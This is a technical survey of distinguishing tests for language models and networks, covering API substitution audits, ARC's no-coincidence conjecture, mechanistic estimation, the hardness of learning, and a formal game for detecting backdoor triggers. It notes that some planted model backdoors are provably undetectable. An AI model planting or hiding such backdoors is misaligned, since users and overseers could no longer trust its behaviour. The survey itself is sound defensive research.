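In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of 10 replies per prompt and up to 50 tokens per reply. At a significance level of 5%, the test detected models altered by watermarking or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) with a median power of 77.4%, an advantage of about 0.72. It was much weaker against the mildest quantisation. It always detected a switch to another model, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three quarters of switches. The team then audited 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 did not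 match the published weights.

The differences a test like this can detect depend on its measure of similarity. Suppose one model replies AA or BB with equal probability, and another replies AB or BA. They never give the same reply, but at each position both use A half the time. If similarity is the number of positions where two replies match, its average is 1 within each set and 1 between them. The distance is then 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the test cannot detect the difference however many samples it uses. A measure that counts only identical replies would detect it immediately. But two long replies are rarely identical, so in practice that measure needs far more data.

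Benchmark scores are an even coarser test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantised models score almost the same as the originals, so a customer who compares scores will usually miss that a provider has substituted one. A dishonest provider can also recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore requires a good test to be accurate, use few queries and withstand such evasion.

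Some resellers seem to substitute one model for another in practice. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited unofficial resellers of access to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's replies to chosen questions with those of known models. On a medical exam, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. A reseller may still switch models after its endpoint passes the test.

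*Model Equality Testing* uses a single reference, but honest providers differ in their randomness settings, repetition penalties and hidden instructions, all of which change the replies. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore tests against a set of legitimate configurations. When its researchers recalibrated Gao's test and the rank-based test to tolerate that variation, neither detected a provider that sent 10% of 200 requests to another model.

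Their own test first adjusts for overall differences in randomness, then counts the individual replies that the claimed model would still be very unlikely to produce. It flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When 10% of 200 requests were diverted to a substitute model, its power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases. Its power was zero in the worst case, even with 400 requests. The substitute in that case was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's platform.

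A test of an explanation of a model needs a similar allowance for harmless differences. A test that compares whole replies would reject an account of how a model does arithmetic for getting the punctuation wrong, even though punctuation is irrelevant to the arithmetic.

### Copies, short explanations and mechanisms

A perfect copy of the model would pass all these tests, so the rules have to limit the explanation's size. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from the full network, which is faithful to itself by definition, and deletes parts as long as the rest provably still meets the chosen standard of faithfulness. It can stop at a circuit from which no single part can be removed, but that circuit may not be the smallest, since removing two parts at once might still work.

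A size limit excludes copies of the model, but a short explanation can still be unreadable. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats understanding as a kind of compression, but points out that a zip file, though shorter than the original, is not obviously easier to understand.

They also separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop, while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. The programs work differently, but no test of their outputs can tell them apart. The non-neural distinguisher for Speck raised the same doubt, because it matched Gohr's network in accuracy but might work differently.

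Tests that look inside the model can detect such differences, but someone has to decide which activations correspond to which step of the explanation. If the rules for matching are too flexible, almost any algorithm fits, and even under strict rules several explanations may fit equally well. One can also stop the model and the explanation at the same point and compare their partial results. For example, after five steps the loop has reached 15, while the formula has no fifth step.

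## The no-coincidence conjecture and the matching sampling principle

Anyone who can read a function's full description can tell it from a random function, so the distinguishing criterion needs a different form when the weights are known. The nonprofit ARC has proposed two alternatives. Its computational no-coincidence conjecture is that a short text can always point to the structure behind a very unlikely property of a circuit. Its matching sampling principle is that an explanation of a network can help predict the network's average output at least as well as running it on random inputs does, with the same amount of compute.

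### The conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has asked why mathematicians are often confident about statements they can't prove, such as the claim that all ten digits are equally common in π. If 11% of the digits were 3s, that would be an outrageous coincidence. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that such coincidences in mathematics always have a reason, though the reason may not be a proof.

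Eric Neyman gave a formal version of the principle in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in February 2025. According to a note opening the forum version, ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and partly bases its confidence in its overall research agenda on it.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits. A gate is reversible if different inputs always give different outputs, and a circuit made only of such gates is a permutation, like a block cipher with a fixed key. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. (Knudsen and Rijmen used nearly the same relation to argue that ciphers should be secure even when the key is known.) The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which receives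 C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

- For every C with property P, there is an advice string, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice string exists.

"Polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.

The conjecture can be stated as a distinguishing game. V receives either a circuit with property P or a random circuit, along with the advice most likely to make V accept it. V's true positive rate must be 1 and its false positive rate at most 0.01, so its advantage is at least 0.99. V can read the whole circuit, but the triviality problem doesn't arise, because a single V has to work for every circuit with the property. The advice also can't simply be an instruction to accept, because the same instruction would make V accept random circuits.

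### How unlikely the property is

Neyman estimates the chance that a random circuit has property P by treating the circuit as a random permutation. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits can take any value. Each of them gives an output that ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If these events are roughly independent, the chance that none of them happens is

Pr[P] ≈ (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

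For n = 3, the circuit has nine bits, and 64 of its inputs end in three zeros. Each has a 1/8 chance of giving an output that does too, so the chance that none does is (7/8)⁶⁴, or about 0.0002. (A permutation never repeats an output, which lowers the exact figure to about 0.0001.) The chance falls extremely fast as n grows:

| n | Inputs ending in n zeros | Chance for each | Chance that C has property P |
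|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 1/8 | about 0.0002 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1/32 | about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1/1,024 | about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ |

For larger n, the property is so unlikely that chance shouldn't produce it in any circuit of reasonable size. Neyman suggests circuits with n² layers of n gates each, where each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits. For n = 20, there are at most about e^160,000 such circuits, and each would have the property with probability about e^(−1,050,000).

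Some circuits have property P because of their structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones. The advice string could contain this fact, and V could confirm it by checking the last n wires.

V may also accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. The first n bits then don't affect whether an output ends in zeros, so only 2ⁿ cases are left, and the chance that none of them gives such an output is about 1/e, or 37%. V presumably can't distinguish the circuits of this kind that have the property from those that don't, so it has to accept them all when the advice says that the first n bits don't change. The conjecture allows this because such circuits are very rare among random ones. An advice string is therefore weaker than a proof, since it shows only that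 the property would not be an outrageous coincidence for this circuit.

Running the circuit doesn't help V much. For n = 100, a random circuit gives an output ending in 100 zeros for only about one in 10³⁰ relevant inputs, so any practical number of test runs would look the same whether or not the circuit had the property.

### Versions that were too easy

ARC tried several other statements first. An ARC researcher describes one of them in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns a graph with three groups of 10,000 points, where each pair of points from different groups is linked with probability 1/100. Such a graph has about a million triangles, so well over ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC found that a verifier with a short advice string can detect this kind of excess in time proportional to the number of links, which is too little time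 to count the triangles. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to a matrix quantity called the permanent. But the result held for a relatively uninteresting reason, so ARC moved on to circuits.

The first statement about circuits covered those with n input bits and one output bit, and the surprising property was that the output is always 1. This statement had two flaws. The property isn't surprising, because many random circuits, especially deep ones, compute a constant function. V also didn't need any advice, since it could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1.

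Neyman and colleagues then tried circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because an all-zero output may be too rare to find, but random circuits of this kind still don't behave like random functions. Reversible gates are meant to fix this, since a permutation can't be constant. But one commenter pointed out that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates, a standard reversible gate, always sends the all-zero input to the all-zero output. No such circuit could have property P, so the conjecture would be trivially true. Neyman's random circuits avoid this by using all 40,320 possible gates.

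### From 99% to 100%

The 99% figure separates the conjecture from a statement that hardly anyone believes. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check, and in coNP if every "no" has one. Whether C has property P is a coNP question, because a single input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros proves that the answer is no.

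Deciding whether a circuit has property P is also one of the hardest problems in coNP. To show this, Neyman takes an ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, and builds a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The new circuit changes nothing if D(x) = 1, and otherwise flips every bit of z. If an input ends in n zeros, the output does too only if D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. (The post's footnote states this backwards.) Deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is a standard hard problem.

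If V never accepted a circuit without the property, its advice strings would be certificates for property P, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists think the two classes are different, and so do the ARC researchers who replied to comments on the post. The researchers find the 99% version more plausible because V only has to detect that a circuit isn't typical. For example, V could count the gates of each type and accept any circuit whose proportions are far from those of a random one, without determining whether it has the property.

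*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a forum post from March 2025, describes a way to push the 99% closer to 100%. A circuit is a false alarm if V accepts it although it lacks property P. Deciding whether a circuit C is a false alarm is an NP problem, so an efficient algorithm can convert C into another circuit, f(C), that lacks P exactly when C is a false alarm. A stricter verifier accepts C only when given advice that makes V accept both C and f(C). If C has P, so does f(C), and V accepts both. If C is a false alarm, f(C) lacks P, so V accepts f(C) only if it is a false alarm too.

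The method also needs an assumption that the post calls Reduction-Regularity, which is roughly that each round of this procedure catches at least a fixed share of the remaining false positives. If the share were one half, seven rounds would reduce the false positive rate from 1% to less than 0.01%. But V's running time could grow exponentially in 1/ε, where ε is the false positive rate.

Researchers at ARC replied that they found the amplified version plausible with that running time, but didn't see why the assumption should hold. They were more sceptical of a faster version, whose running time would grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so V could then still run in polynomial time with a rate too low for even one false alarm, which would again make NP equal to coNP.

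As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture, and both would probably be difficult. The amplification post leans toward the conjecture being false, but notes that it would be true if NP equalled coNP. A refutation would therefore show that NP and coNP differ, which would also settle the P versus NP problem. Neyman suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

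### Objections to the conjecture

One commenter on the ARC post thought the general principle was almost certainly false. Some patterns in mathematics hold for a very long time before breaking, and some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, so it would be strange if no coincidence ever combined the two. ARC replied that a reason can be a heuristic argument, a plausible but unproven line of reasoning, and that V doesn't have to interpret the advice as a proof. The commenter answered that any formal system for heuristic arguments would have blind spots, and that most true statements have no shorter explanation than "we checked it and its true".

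ARC's best answer to the objection about arbitrary facts is that some coincidences should be expected when there are many candidates. If ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 possibilities, and each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true, and no one should expect a reason for each. The principle applies only when a coincidence would be unlikely even among all the candidates, which is why ARC chose a property with a probability of e^(−2ⁿ). This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that every real exception has a short explanation.

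There is a little experimental evidence. ARC's researchers generated small random circuits with property P, and in each case it was obvious from looking at the circuit why it had P. This is weak evidence about large circuits, because small ones have little room for structure that is hard to see.

Even if the conjecture is true, it may be of limited use, because it implies that good advice exists but not that anyone can find it. Neyman concedes that the advice might also work without describing the circuit's structure in any natural sense.

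ARC cares about the conjecture because it wants to find the structure that makes a trained neural network's loss far lower than a randomised one's. Another algorithm would use an explanation of that structure to estimate the risk of rare failures or to detect when a model behaves normally for an abnormal reason, so a person wouldn't need to understand it. If the conjecture turned out to be false for a substantial reason, ARC might lose confidence that networks are explainable in this sense and change its research direction.

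A trained network also depends on facts that have no explanation inside it. Language models follow "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does. Another commenter on the ARC post argued that knowledge accounts for most of a model's good performance, and asked whether a compressed lookup table would count as an explanation. ARC's best guess was that an explanation would include regularities like "Barack Obama" as facts, just as the model does. The commenter replied that other parts of making AI safe are harder than this, namely detecting catastrophic outputs and learning things about a model's inputs that no dataset reveals. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher, allows learning about the data from samples, because nothing has optimised the data to fool anyone, but requires working out the model's behaviour from its parameters.

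### When randomised networks behave like random functions

Reversible circuits are very different from the neural networks that people want to explain. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for randomised networks to replace them. These networks would have to behave like random functions, but the most common kind does not. Dunbar and Aaronson cite several studies in which randomised networks favoured simple functions, including a 2024 paper by Teney and colleagues subtitled *Random networks are not random functions*.

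The difference comes from the activation function σ, the nonlinear operation that a network applies to each number between layers. The popular ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, while tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Dunbar and Aaronson take two fixed inputs and calculate the correlation k between the values they produce at the same neuron, over all random draws of the weights. They scale the weights so that each value keeps a variance of 1. In a very wide network, each layer then changes the correlation from k to

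C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²]

where z, z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussian variables and z₁ and z₂ have correlation k. Writing σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family suited to Gaussian variables, turns this into a power series with no negative coefficients:

C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / E[σ(z)²]

The first coefficient, a₀, is the average of σ(z). Two uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated only if C(0) = 0, which requires a₀ = 0. For ReLU, a₀ is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and C(0) is 1/π. A single layer therefore gives two unrelated inputs a correlation of 0.32. Subtracting 0.40 from ReLU's output makes its average zero and reverses the trend. If two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives:

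| Layers | ReLU | ReLU minus 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

With plain ReLU, the correlation approaches 1, so a deep network maps nearly all inputs of the same length to nearly the same output. With shifted ReLU, each layer eventually multiplies the correlation by about 0.73. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation decays exponentially with depth exactly when σ is nonlinear and averages to zero over Gaussian inputs. Tanh meets both conditions because it is nonlinear and its positive and negative values cancel.

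This result holds in the limit of infinite width. In a network of width n, the outputs also depend on each other through terms of order 1/n, which can grow with depth. To keep these terms small, the width generally has to grow exponentially with the depth, and the remaining dependence then shrinks only polynomially as the network gets wider. For random reversible circuits, Gay and colleagues proved in 2025 that the dependence between outputs is exponentially small. The result for networks also relies on an approximation that ignores terms of order 1/n².

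Near-independence on a fixed set of inputs is also much weaker than pseudorandomness, which must hold against a distinguisher that chooses its own inputs. The tanh networks in the theorem have no constant terms, so changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output. A distinguisher that queries x and −x can therefore tell such a network from a random function almost every time. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it excludes inputs that are multiples of each other.

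Dunbar and Aaronson then adapt the conjecture to tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, width n and depth proportional to log n. Their surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. The conditions on V and the advice string stay the same.

However, this property doesn't seem to be rare as stated. Each output is all negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average one of the 2ⁿ inputs gives such an output. If the outputs were independent, the chance that none did would be about 1/e, or 37%. No verifier could then accept every network with the property and still reject 99% of random networks. ARC's version avoids this because its property covers 2²ⁿ inputs, far more than the 2ⁿ needed to expect one exception. Applying the network condition to only half of the outputs would also raise the expected number of exceptions far above one. Dunbar and Aaronson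 take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

### Matching the performance of sampling

In 2025, ARC reorganised its research around estimating a network's average output, such as its average loss or the probability that it does something catastrophic. The usual method is to average the network's outputs on N random inputs, which gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. The matching sampling principle is that a good explanation makes it possible to estimate the average at least as accurately, with the same amount of compute, by reasoning about the weights.

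Using sampling as the baseline addresses the objection that a low loss is enough to distinguish a trained network from a randomised one. Measuring the loss is a form of sampling, so an explanation gets credit only for what it adds beyond sampling.

In ARC's formulation, every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights. For every tolerance ε, three things must hold:

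- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- G's average squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs.
- G is mechanistic.

An earlier version had a loophole, because the explanation π could simply state the average. ARC closed it by splitting the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. π has to be fixed before c is drawn at random, and G then has to estimate the average over x for that c. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many for π to list an answer for each.

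The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, it means that G doesn't extrapolate from the behaviour it has observed to behaviour it hasn't. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and G then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation links those 100 inputs to the rest. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but G can't return 1 without it. Sampling itself would satisfy the principle without this third condition, so the principle relies on a term that ARC can't yet define. Even so, a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

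For networks in general, ARC aims only to match sampling, because some have little structure to exploit. When a network does have structure, a method that uses it can need far fewer runs than sampling. Suppose an output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability from about a million runs and multiply the results.

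### Results for random networks

ARC has made the most progress with randomised networks, where no explanation is needed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic network in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Wu and colleagues estimate the average output of one particular network over random Gaussian inputs, whereas Dunbar and Aaronson hold the inputs fixed and average over random weights.

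Their method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of the activations from layer to layer without running the network on any input. For a single ReLU neuron whose input is a standard Gaussian variable, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), while an average of 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. With many neurons, the algorithm also has to track how they vary together. It uses cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the averages and covariances. Cumulants of third order and higher are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the activations are from Gaussian. Tracking more orders gives a better estimate but takes longer.

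Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and a small enough tolerance ε, their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε² in a network of width n, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling.

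The theory also made testable predictions. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error should shrink like 1/n^K as the network's width n grows, and in the experiments it did. The analysis also showed that a simpler version of the algorithm would stop improving with width, which the experiments confirmed. Similarly, in linear cryptanalysis, an analysis of the cipher predicts the size of the bias before anyone measures it.

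Cumulant propagation is especially good at estimating rare events. Sampling with 5,695 inputs is worse than guessing zero for any event with a probability below about 1 in 5,700. With a similar amount of computation, cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30% for events 100 times rarer.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its summary of the paper, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that its algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice because nobody has optimised them for real hardware. ARC also has estimators for other random problems, such as the permanents of random matrices, and describes some of them in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. Nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep or very narrow random networks.

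Trained networks are the main obstacle. Cumulant propagation works because a randomised network's activations are nearly Gaussian, but training can make specific higher-order departures from Gaussian behaviour important. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice after each training step, so that the estimator tracks the right departures. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, given a record of the training, a mechanistic method can match any other method of estimating an average. If so, one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

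The estimator for randomised networks could also serve as a reference for trained ones. If a trained network's average output is many standard deviations from the estimator's prediction, then by the no-coincidence principle there must be a structural reason, and the advice should supply it. Nobody has yet shown how to do this in an interesting case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

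The same overview gives a reason to follow training instead of studying only the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, the advice would have to come from a record of how the network was made.

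## Networks that no efficient test can tell apart

No efficient distinguisher that lacks the key can tell a pseudorandom function from a random one, and a small neural network can compute a pseudorandom function. *Hard to Explain* (2024), a study of how hard it is to explain a model's decisions, uses the fact that an efficient algorithm can turn any circuit of logic gates into a multilayer perceptron. One can therefore write a cipher as a network, with the key among its weights. The network's outputs would look random to anyone who could only query it, although a short program produces them all. So no efficient distinguisher that relies only on queries can succeed on every small network.

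The network can be shallow. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, reports that five layers of majority gates are enough if Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, are hard to factor. A majority gate is a simple artificial neuron that outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

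### Learning from examples

Leslie Valiant proposed the standard model of learning in 1984. A learner receives random inputs x with their answers f(x), where f is an unknown member of a known class, such as the functions that small circuits compute. It must output a hypothesis h that satisfies

Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. A class is efficiently learnable if some algorithm manages this for every f in the class and every distribution of inputs, in time polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and 1/δ. Since any predictor that beats guessing also gives a distinguisher, nobody can efficiently learn a pseudorandom function.

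Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, showed that much simpler classes are also hard to learn. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt any number of messages and collect pairs of ciphertext and message, which are labelled examples of the decryption function. An algorithm that could learn this function from examples would break the system. Yet a small circuit containing the secret key can compute the function.

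Using this idea, Kearns and Valiant proved that an efficient learner for Boolean formulae, finite automata or threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers could break the RSA cryptosystem and factor Blum integers. They describe these threshold circuits as a form of simplified neural network. The result holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing and may output any hypothesis that is efficient to evaluate. If breaking RSA and factoring Blum integers are as hard as assumed, no efficient general method can produce accurate surrogates from examples, whether or not a person could read the surrogates.

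Later work studied networks closer to those in use, with ReLU activations and Gaussian inputs. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, proved that such networks are hard to learn with three hidden layers. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved hardness with two, and also covered learners that may choose their own inputs.

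| Hidden layers | What the learner sees | Is there an efficient algorithm for the whole class? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers to chosen inputs | Yes |
| 2 | Random examples | No, if the "learning with rounding" problem is hard |
| 3 | Random examples | No, if local pseudorandom generators exist |
| Some larger fixed number | Answers to chosen inputs | No, under either of two standard cryptographic assumptions |

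Researchers have extracted deeper networks by querying them. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern the hardest networks in each class, because the extracted networks may have been easier.

### Tests that read the whole truth table

If a function has few enough inputs, a test can read its entire truth table, the list of its outputs on all 2ⁿ inputs. Razborov and Rudich (1997), in *Natural Proofs*, studied such tests to explain why it is so hard to prove that a particular function needs large circuits. They looked at properties of truth tables that meet three conditions:

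- Constructivity: an algorithm can check the property in time polynomial in the length of the table.
- Largeness: a noticeable share of all functions have the property. For a table of length N, this means at least 1 in N^k for some fixed k.
- Usefulness: no function with small circuits has the property.

Such a property gives a distinguisher that outputs "random" whenever a function has it. The distinguisher is never wrong about a function with small circuits, and it is right about a noticeable share of random functions. Tests like this exist for some weak classes of circuits. For example, if a circuit has only a few layers of AND and OR gates, there is some way to fix most of its inputs that makes its output constant. A random function almost never has this weakness, and a test can check for it by trying every way of fixing that many inputs.

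Razborov and Rudich proved that no efficient test can tell the truth tables of small circuits in general from random tables, if there are pseudorandom generators that take nearly exponential time to break. Suppose a keyed function has 20-bit inputs and a 1,000-bit key. Its truth table has about a million entries, which a computer can fill in quickly. A test with unlimited time could almost always tell this table from a random one, since the keys account for at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the 2^1,048,576 possible tables. Trying every key would take too long, so an efficient test would need a shortcut, and a shortcut that worked for all small circuits would break the generators.

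The same problem probably applies to threshold circuits, because Razborov and Rudich cite an argument that these circuits can also compute pseudorandom functions. They compare looking for such a property to "breaking a secret code determined by the class we are working against".

A test that works for a whole class is more useful than an ordinary distinguisher, which may not help predict any outputs. *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs* (Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2016) shows how to turn such a test into a learning algorithm, provided the class is powerful enough. The method uses the unknown function f to build a generator whose outputs are all truth tables of functions with small circuits. Because the test can tell these tables from random ones, a known procedure can use it to build a circuit that predicts f slightly better than guessing. Further steps improve the circuit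 until it is right on most inputs.

The learner must be able to query f. This method gave the first learning algorithm for circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR, NOT and gates that count modulo a prime, although its running time grows somewhat faster than a polynomial. An interpretability researcher with a similar test for a class of networks could therefore produce an accurate surrogate for every network in the class, but a person might not be able to understand the surrogates.

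### Subset parity

A function can also look random to a large family of tests and still follow a simple rule. In the subset parity problem, someone secretly picks a subset S of n input bits, and the function outputs the parity of the bits in S. If S contains the first and third of three bits, the input 110 gives 1 and the input 111 gives 0.

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, even if their subsets differ by a single bit, so a nearly correct guess predicts the output no better than a completely wrong one. In linear cryptanalysis terms, the output has a bias of 1/2, the largest possible, with the correct parity and a bias of zero with every other parity.

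No method that relies on averages can efficiently find the subset of bits that defines a parity. A statistical query returns an average over all inputs, such as how often the output equals the third bit, with a small error. The squared correlations of any such query with all the parities add up to at most 1, so with an error of 0.001, one query can detect at most a million subsets. With 100 input bits there are about 10³⁰ subsets, so finding the right one could take around 10²⁴ queries. Chen and colleagues used parities to prove, without any cryptographic assumption, that statistical queries can't efficiently learn networks with two hidden layers either.

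Gradient descent has the same difficulty, because each update averages over examples. *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum post, argues that its chance of reaching even 51% accuracy in polynomial time is exponentially small. The post presents this argument as an intuition, and the rigorous results apply to algorithms that see only noisy averages.

Linear algebra solves the problem easily. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for the bits in S and 0 for the others. Each example then gives an equation in which addition is XOR:

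- 110 gives 1, so s₁ + s₂ = 1
- 011 gives 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1
- 111 gives 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Combining the first and last equations gives s₃ = 1, and then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. With 100 bits, about 200 random examples are almost certainly enough, and solving the equations takes on the order of a million steps. Someone who can choose the inputs needs only 100 queries, each with a single bit set to 1. A small network can compute the parity as a chain of XORs, and anyone who read a neatly built one could see which bits it uses. A researcher who tried only correlations would still conclude that the outputs were random.

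### The defence game

Access to the weights doesn't always solve the problem. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a distinguishing game in which the defender can read the whole function. It is about backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on particular inputs, called triggers. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a given class.
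2. The referee draws a trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin and gives the defender either f with a random input or f* with the trigger.

The defender receives the full description of the function, the input, the output on that input and random examples. Detection means identifying which of the two cases holds, so a defender who is right with probability 1 − δ has an advantage of 1 − 2δ. The trigger must be drawn at random after f is chosen, because otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look the same.

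The defender's task is easier here than searching a model for hidden changes, because the defender is given the suspicious input along with the function. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some planted changes to a model are undetectable to a defender who has no such input.

For a defender with unlimited time, the lowest achievable error is proportional to ε times the class's VC dimension, up to the 50% error of pure guessing. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class's functions can produce every possible combination of answers. If it is 1,000 and ε is one in a billion, the error is on the order of one in a million. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from a small sample, takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the given input, and raises the alarm if the actual output is different. This works because f* has to be an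 unusual function to differ from f in so few places.

The same method works in polynomial time if the class is efficiently learnable, so learnability implies defendability. The converse fails, at least if programs can consult a random oracle. A class of random functions is impossible to learn but trivial to defend, because any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions would give a similar example without the oracle.

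Small circuits in general are not efficiently defendable, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that no efficient observer can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour a rewritten version came from. No efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game, so the circuit and trigger contain the information needed to distinguish the cases.

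Defence can sometimes take very little computation if the defender reads the mechanism, as with decision trees. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. If the trigger reaches a leaf after a checks in f and after b checks in f*, then f and f* disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, which is at least a share 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. So a + b must be at least 60, and at least one of the two leaves must be 30 or more checks deep. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in f with a probability of at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a million. The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in f*, and the defender only has to run the tree once and count the checks.

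Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it uses the way the function computes its answer. They have few other examples, and an obvious extension to Boolean formulae fails. It is not known whether formulae are efficiently defendable at all.

### Searching for circuits inside a network

Interpretability researchers often want more than a yes-or-no answer, such as the smallest circuit responsible for a behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many such problems for multilayer perceptrons. One is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that, on its own, gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. Checking a proposed circuit on that input takes a single run, but a network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons to search.

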